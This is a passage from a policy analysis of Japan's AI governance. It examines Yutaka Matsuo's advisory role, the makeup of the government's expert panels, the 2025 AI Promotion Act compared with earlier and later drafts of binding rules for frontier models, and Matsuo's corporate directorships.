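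The fullest outside assessment is a review by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo, which KeAi Publishing covered in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* in October 2026. They are sympathetic to that choice. Yokoyama argues that Japan's urgent problem is what it loses by not using AI, because farming, nursing and construction are short of workers and the engineers who maintain companies' ageing software are about to retire. In their surveys, Japanese respondents were among the best at answering factual questions about AI but the least confident that they understood it. They think voluntary rules can work in Japan because companies are used to following advice from ministries and care about their reputation.

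Personal use of generative AI rose sharply after the Act passed, and trials within companies approached international levels. The Act deserves limited credit, because the technology improved a great deal over the same months and people elsewhere were adopting it too. The gap between large and small companies in putting AI to real use did not narrow. Wang argues that this is because promotion makes AI cheaper to try but does not give small companies the money, engineers and managerial authority to replace their systems and reorganise their work.

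Matsuo anticipated part of this in 2022, when he proposed subsidies to help smaller manufacturers train staff and run trial projects. If Wang is right, subsidised trials will not be enough. The neighbourhood AI shops look more promising because they would supply the missing engineers and remain after the trials end.

Wang and Yokoyama raise a more serious worry about safety. They argue that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare events with very large consequances, and that a law built around promoting AI may make it harder to introduce binding rules when Japan needs them. They also give the best reply to this worry, which is that the government revises the basic plan every year, continued to do so through a change of prime minister, and can adjust its policy without amending the Act.

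That is a good answer for problems that build up gradually, such as slow adoption, but it is much less convincing for a sudden disaster, because a plan cannot add powers that the Act lacks. Defenders can add that existing laws still apply, and that Matsuo announced a working group on AI legislation only 13 months after the Act passed. That was quick, but it was also a partial concession to the critics.

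### Risk

Matsuo tends to treat risk as an engineering problem. At the 2024 roundtable, the moderator raised concerns about employment, social stability and security. Matsuo replied that developers needed to be clearer about what data their models learn from, and needed guardrails against output that could lead to danger or discrimination. He called for research on such issues but did not address employment.

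The moderator had earlier asked about the technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Matsuo said this was not necessarily a good place to start, because the discussion would drift, and turned to industrial productivity. He did not rule out the singularity, and in the same answer he predicted several more breakthroughs. That makes the omission harder to defend, because anyone who expects AI to advance that far has reason to ask what could go wrong.

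In March 2025, in slides on the future of engineers, Matsuo took the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a sign of a new kind of science based on models with too many parameters for people to follow. He wrote that more people would come to trust things beyond human understanding, such as medicines made from compounds that AI had discovered. The following month, according to the Boston Global Forum's summary, he said that the inner workings of large networks were still partly mysterious, though research was gradually revealing them.

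Safety researchers worry about the same fact, because it is hard to check what a system will do if nobody understands how it works. Matsuo was hopeful and told engineers that a good era was coming. The risk he discussed in those slides was that DeepSeek's chatbot might leak information, a concern that had led Toyota and SoftBank to ban it at work.

In 2026 the government turned its attention to cyberattacks. Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* (2026) reported that in May, after the arrival of Claude Mythos, Prime Minister Takaichi described the search for software vulnerabilities as a "race against time". In June, partly in response to this threat, Matsuo announced a working group on legislation. This went further than his calls for research in 2024, but reviewing legislation does not commit him to any particular rule.

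The strongest warning Matsuo has contributed to came from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which he joined in February 2026. According to Matsuo Lab, the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants. In its preliminary report, released on 1 July, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to a summary by the United Nations (2026). Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) reports that the panel also saw no guarantee that more capable systems would avoid causing catastrophic harm.

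This is much stronger than anything in Matsuo's 2024 and 2025 talks. His laboratory, the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab, translated the report into Japanese and says in *Japanese Translation of the UN “Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific* that he helped to prepare it. But a report by 40 people is poor evidence of what any one of them thinks about superintelligence, loss of control or slowing AI development, and the talks and slides discussed here do not give Matsuo's position on these. They are only part of his public record, which also includes a review of Ray Kurzweil's book on the singularity and a talk in April 2026 at a Tokyo event on how AI and humans can coexist.

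## Who else advises the government on AI, and how concentrated is the advice?

The University of Tokyo has had more seats than any other institution on the AI Strategy Council and the expert panel that followed it, but not a majority on either. Three of the eight people on the council's official list were from the university. They were Matsuo, Arisa Ema, who studies how societies govern AI, and Yoshihiro Kawahara, a professor in Matsuo's engineering school. All three joined the panel in September 2025, and its membership list shows 16 members.

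The government drew most of the panel from Matsuo's two earlier bodies. All eight council members joined, along with five others from the AI Institutional Study Group. The three newcomers were Ren Ito of the AI developer Sakana AI, Yosuke Okada of ABEJA and Masaya Mori of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY. Their addition made company members the largest group, with seven seats to the universities' five.

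Eight of the study group's 14 members did not move to the panel. One was Ryutaro Okada, JDLA's executive director, so the association lost its own seat, although its chair runs the panel. Another was Yuka Kakinuma of a national association of consumer advisers, the study group's only member from a consumer body. The panel started without a consumer representative and does not seem to have gained one, since all 16 members attended in November 2025 and the attendance lists for April and June 2026 include nobody new.

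Advice on consumer questions comes separately from the Consumer Commission, an advisory body in the Cabinet Office that has its own panel on AI. On 26 November 2026 the panel discussed an outline report on how AI affects consumers' decisions, according to the news site 日本時事新聞. The outline calls for safeguards that work even when consumers do not realise they have been harmed.

Artists also have little voice on the expert panel. Their closest advocate there is Yohei Sadoshima, whose company Cork represents manga artists and novelists. In April 2026 he spoke largely for creators who work with AI. He said they risk more criticism in Japan than abroad.

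### The advisers before Matsuo

Several people have advised the government on AI for about as long as Matsuo has. In 2016 Yuko Harayama chaired a Cabinet Office panel on AI and society that included both Matsuo and Ema. Two years later Ema, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Miho Naganuma of NEC sat on the council that wrote Japan's principles for human-centred AI. All five are on today's expert panel. Officials have good reason to reappoint people who know the subject, but as a result much of the advice comes from a group that formed before ChatGPT existed.

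Yuichiro Anzai, a cognitive scientist and former president of Keio University, was the senior figure in the years before Matsuo's chairmanship. In June 2018 he chaired the AI Technology Strategy Council, whose members were mostly heads of organisations, including the presidents of RIKEN and the University of Tokyo. He later chaired the council that oversaw the national AI strategy, according to his profile at the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research. Kitano, who also belonged to that council, led a group preparing a new strategy in 2021. The Cabinet Office's *第 3 回 新 AI 戦略検討会議 議事要旨* (2021) lists five members, none of them from the University of Tokyo.

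Osamu Sudoh, then a professor at the University of Tokyo and later at Chuo University, had more influence on the rules. He chaired the human-centred principles council and still chairs the communications ministry's AI network council, which has discussed AI guidelines since the 2010s. In 2019 the government adopted seven principles: human-centred AI, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. The ten principles of the AI Guidelines for Business are the same seven, with the combined one split into three and safety added.

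Sudoh's ministry council also produced draft guidelines for AI developers in 2017 and guidelines on the use of AI in 2019, both of which went into the business guidelines. Matsuo's council discussed the merged text, but much of its content was older. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the expert panel, said in April 2026 that Japanese companies base their AI governance on the business guidelines. A separate group of experts is now revising the section on risks. It had met three times by late October, and the secretariat had not published its explanatory papers for any of the meetings, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026).

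The University of Tokyo was already prominent in this older network. The table shows how many people on the ministry council's 2019 and August 2026 lists, and on the lists of Matsuo's bodies, had a post at the university.

| Body | Members | With a University of Tokyo post |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's AI network council, 2019 | 43 | 12 |
| AI Strategy Council | 8 | 3 |
| AI Institutional Study Group | 14 | 1 |
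| Expert panel on AI strategy, 2025 | 16 | 3 |
| Ministry's AI network council, 2026 | 25 | 6 |

The 2026 figure for the ministry's council is on the high side because it counts an emeritus, a visiting and a special professor. Even so, the university's share was larger on Sudoh's council in 2019 than it is on Matsuo's panel now, so Matsuo can't be the main reason for the university's representation.

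The ministry's council also has a subgroup on AI governance with a wider range of members. Its 32 members include managers from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services and SoftBank, and a representative of the housewives' association Shufuren. Two members lead organisations concerned with advanced AI: Koichi Takahashi of the AI Alignment Network and Hiroshi Yamakawa of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative. The foreign companies that supply most of Japan's generative AI have no representatives on Matsuo's panel.

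Sudoh's interests are also broader than Matsuo's. In *先進的生成AIシステムとAI人材育成*, 須藤 (2025) proposed that universities bring together business, civil society, workers, lawyers and scientists to debate advanced AI. He called for steady work on several scenarios for artificial general intelligence, a subject Matsuo steered away from at the 2024 roundtable.

### RIKEN AIP

RIKEN set up AIP in 2016, with money from the education ministry, as a national centre for basic AI research. The centre works on machine learning methods, their use in fields such as medicine and materials, and the ethics and law of AI. Masashi Sugiyama, a machine learning researcher, became its director that year and remained a professor at the University of Tokyo.

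Sugiyama specialises in learning from imperfect data. A program that detects a disease normally learns from records marked "ill" and records marked "healthy", but hospitals often have only confirmed cases and many unmarked records, some of which belong to people with the disease. If researchers can estimate what share of the unmarked records belongs to ill people, they can use the confirmed cases to work out how much those people contribute to the program's error on the unmarked records, and subtract it. The remainder approximates the error on healthy people, so the program can learn without any records marked "healthy".

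RIKEN has no seat on any of the bodies Matsuo chairs, but it used to be closer to the centre of policy. Its president sat on Anzai's council in 2018, and Sugiyama was an observer. That February, Sugiyama attended a discussion at the government's top science council, along with Anzai and the head of Preferred Networks. In 2019, three of the 43 members of Sudoh's council came from RIKEN, including Sugiyama and Hiroshi Nakagawa, who led AIP's work on AI in society.

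Sugiyama was no longer on the ministry council's list by September 2025, and RIKEN now sends only an observer. RIKEN still has people on lower-level bodies. Nakagawa, now a visiting researcher at AIP, is on the governance subgroup, as is Takahashi, who directs a RIKEN programme to build AI models for scientific research. Mihoko Otake, an AIP team director, sits on the education ministry's information committee with Kawahara. These posts give RIKEN a say in the guidelines and in research policy, but less in the basic plan or the AI law.

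The change in how the government picks advisers probably explains part of this. Anzai's council gave seats to institutions, so a national research centre was an obvious choice. The AI Strategy Council was a small group of individuals, half of them from companies or law firms.

The National Institute of Informatics, which leads an open project to build Japanese language models, has one professor on the governance subgroup and another on the education ministry's committee, but no seat on Matsuo's panel.

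### Different advice from the same university

The three University of Tokyo members do not take a common position. Ema, whose background is in the social study of science and technology, has raised rights and accountability more consistently than anyone else on the panel. In April 2026 she argued that companies hesitate to adopt AI partly because technical or legal guidance does not settle questions of ethics, fairness and culture, which have no single answer. She wanted philosophers and anthropologists to work on these questions with engineers, as she said they do in the EU and Singapore. She also proposed that investment targets reward companies that develop AI responsibly.

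In June she said that the draft basic plan had too little on who is accountable for what, and that the strategy for particular industries leaned towards economics and innovation. She argued that fairness matters as well as productivity in public services and care. She did agree with Matsuo that the Cabinet Office's small AI office needed more people.

Kawahara talks mostly about how to spend research money. He told the June meeting that a single company can invest trillions of yen in self-driving cars over ten years, so even Japan's large AI budget could do little more than get projects started. He said the government should check which projects are growing before it chooses the next ones, and judge them by whether they change a whole business rather than by whether a trial succeeds. This advice is useful because the plan supports 19 fields at once.

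Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan AISI, a public institute, was Matsuo's deputy on the study group and is now on the panel. She wants the institute to be able to measure AI systems itself, field by field, and to link companies with the ministries that supervise them. In October she also asked for a central body with real authority over the ministries. Her technical knowledge is valuable, but her institute's powers and budget depend on the policy she advises on.

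That same month the government started a council on AI and digital reform, chaired by ministers, with ten outside experts including Matsuo and Kitano. Nine of the experts spoke at its first meeting, three from Keio and two from the University of Tokyo, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026). The meeting lasted half an hour, so each had little time to speak. Matsuo presented 11 aims for 2030, centred on raising productivity as the workforce shrinks. Kitano predicted that AI would soon be better than 95% of people at 95% of their tasks, and said that Japan should prepare for too many workers as well as too few.

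A 12-member panel under this council is considering which licensed work AI may do and who is liable for what AI agents do. At its first meeting, on 24 November, officials described a shopping agent that is told to spend up to ¥20,000 on earphones and orders a pair for ¥50,000. Their paper does not specify who should pay, 日本時事新聞 reports. Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, belongs to both the council and this panel. He is also listed first among the seven experts reviewing the AI Promotion Act in a working group under Matsuo's panel, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

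### The ruling party's draft law

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) develops its own AI policy proposals. Its project team on AI, led by the lawmaker Masaaki Taira, published a white paper in April 2023, a month before the AI Strategy Council first met. In February 2024, five members of the team's working group proposed binding rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024). The draft went much further than Matsuo's councils later did. They wrote it as volunteers, so it was not party policy. But Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai served on the study group, Jun Okada served on the AI Strategy Council, and Ikegai and Okada are now on the expert panel.

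They argued from two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a powerful model in Japan, and the government cannot assess the risk because it knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the other, an American developer shares information voluntarily in normal times, but when something goes wrong, it responds first to the American and European authorities that can punish it. Japan gets less information, and gets it later, while the damage spreads.

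The state would therefore designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale. They would have seven duties, adapted from promises that American companies had made to the White House:

- test high-risk systems, with outside testers as well as their own
- share information about risks with other companies and the government
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- help outsiders find and report weaknesses
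- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- support research on risks to society

The law would state these duties in general terms, and industry would turn them into detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the state or to a body such as Japan AISI. The state would publish its assessments, and could demand corrections and inspect premises after an incident. The draft left some difficult points open, including how to measure scale, whether to cover models that nobody uses in Japan, and how large the fines should be.

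The 2025 Act has almost none of these mechanisms. The emphasis had already shifted by December 2024, when Cabinet Office officials prepared an outline of the bill. Its first principle was to keep the ability to develop AI in Japan and make Japanese industry more competitive, while transparency and proper use came third. The authors had warned that Japan would soon be the only major power without binding rules, but that comparison became weaker in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the American order they had relied on.

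The idea came back in November 2026, when the working group under Matsuo's panel discussed how to amend the Act. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) describes a first version from 11 November, and the newspaper covered a fuller outline a week later.

| | Draft of February 2024 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Designated developers of large foundation models | Everyone who develops or uses AI | Providers of high-performance AI that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism |
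| Duties | Seven specific duties | Cooperate with government policy | Take safety measures |
| Reports to the state | Compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| State powers | Demand corrections, inspect premises | Investigate, guide and advise | Recommend and order changes |
| Penalties | Fines and criminal penalties | None | Only for failing to report or to obey an order |

The new outline covers foreign providers, which deals with both scenarios in the 2024 draft. It also uses performance and potential for misuse as the test, which seems a better guide to risk than a model's size. It is still only an outline, but Japan is now considering much of what three of Matsuo's fellow advisers proposed 15 months before parliament passed a law that left it out.

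The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) proposes turning Japan into an "AI-driven state" and redesigning industry, government and daily life around AI. The full text, dated 19 May, calls for a shift from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty" and from arguing about how strict rules should be to designing trust. Similar language appears in the second AI Basic Plan two months later, but the party may not have been the source, since members of Matsuo's panel were using the same terms in April. In October 2026 the LDP's partner in government, Nippon Ishin, asked for guidance by the end of the year on how far AI may do the work of tax accountants, patent attorneys and other licensed professions, and officials put the request before the new 12-member panel.

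### Matsuo's company ties

Matsuo joined the board of SoftBank Group in 2019, well before he chaired the AI Strategy Council. He became a director of the AI Robot Association in 2024 and of Panasonic Holdings in 2025, both while he was the government's leading outside adviser on AI. He discloses these posts and their dates on his Matsuo Lab profile.

He is an outside director of both companies, so he supervises management without running the business. He still has a legal duty to each company, and both have a stake in AI policy. In June 2026 Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI, told his panel that the government expected more than ¥100 trillion of public and private investment in AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040. In July, Prime Minister Takaichi ordered support for the development, mass production and use of AI robots, the field in which the AI Robot Association works.

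None of this is evidence that Matsuo has steered money or policy towards an organisation he serves. He was arguing for robotics by 2016, before he held any of these three posts. Ministries decide who gets subsidies, as they did with the GENIAC support for his laboratory. The concern is that he chairs the discussion and often settles the final wording of documents that affect these organisations.

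Other members have interests too. Kunihiro Tanaka runs the data centre company Sakura Internet, and in April he told the panel that Japan must secure more computing capacity. Readers can take his interest into account because the official list names his company. Matsuo's entry gives only his university post. The communications ministry's list does the same for him, though it gives another professor's university title and the company he runs. Adding members' directorships to these lists would be easy and would let readers judge for themselves.

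His laboratory also supplies some of the panel's evidence. At the October 2026 meeting, officials presented METI's comparison of AI use by occupation, based on the lab's Japan AI Index, which uses anonymised data from Anthropic's Claude. The comparison showed that people in Japan used Claude more than the world average for computing and office work, and less in occupations such as transport and food service. The officials warned that the index does not directly measure overall adoption or productivity gains. Matsuo is also on the six-member working group that will choose the measures of success for the basic plan.
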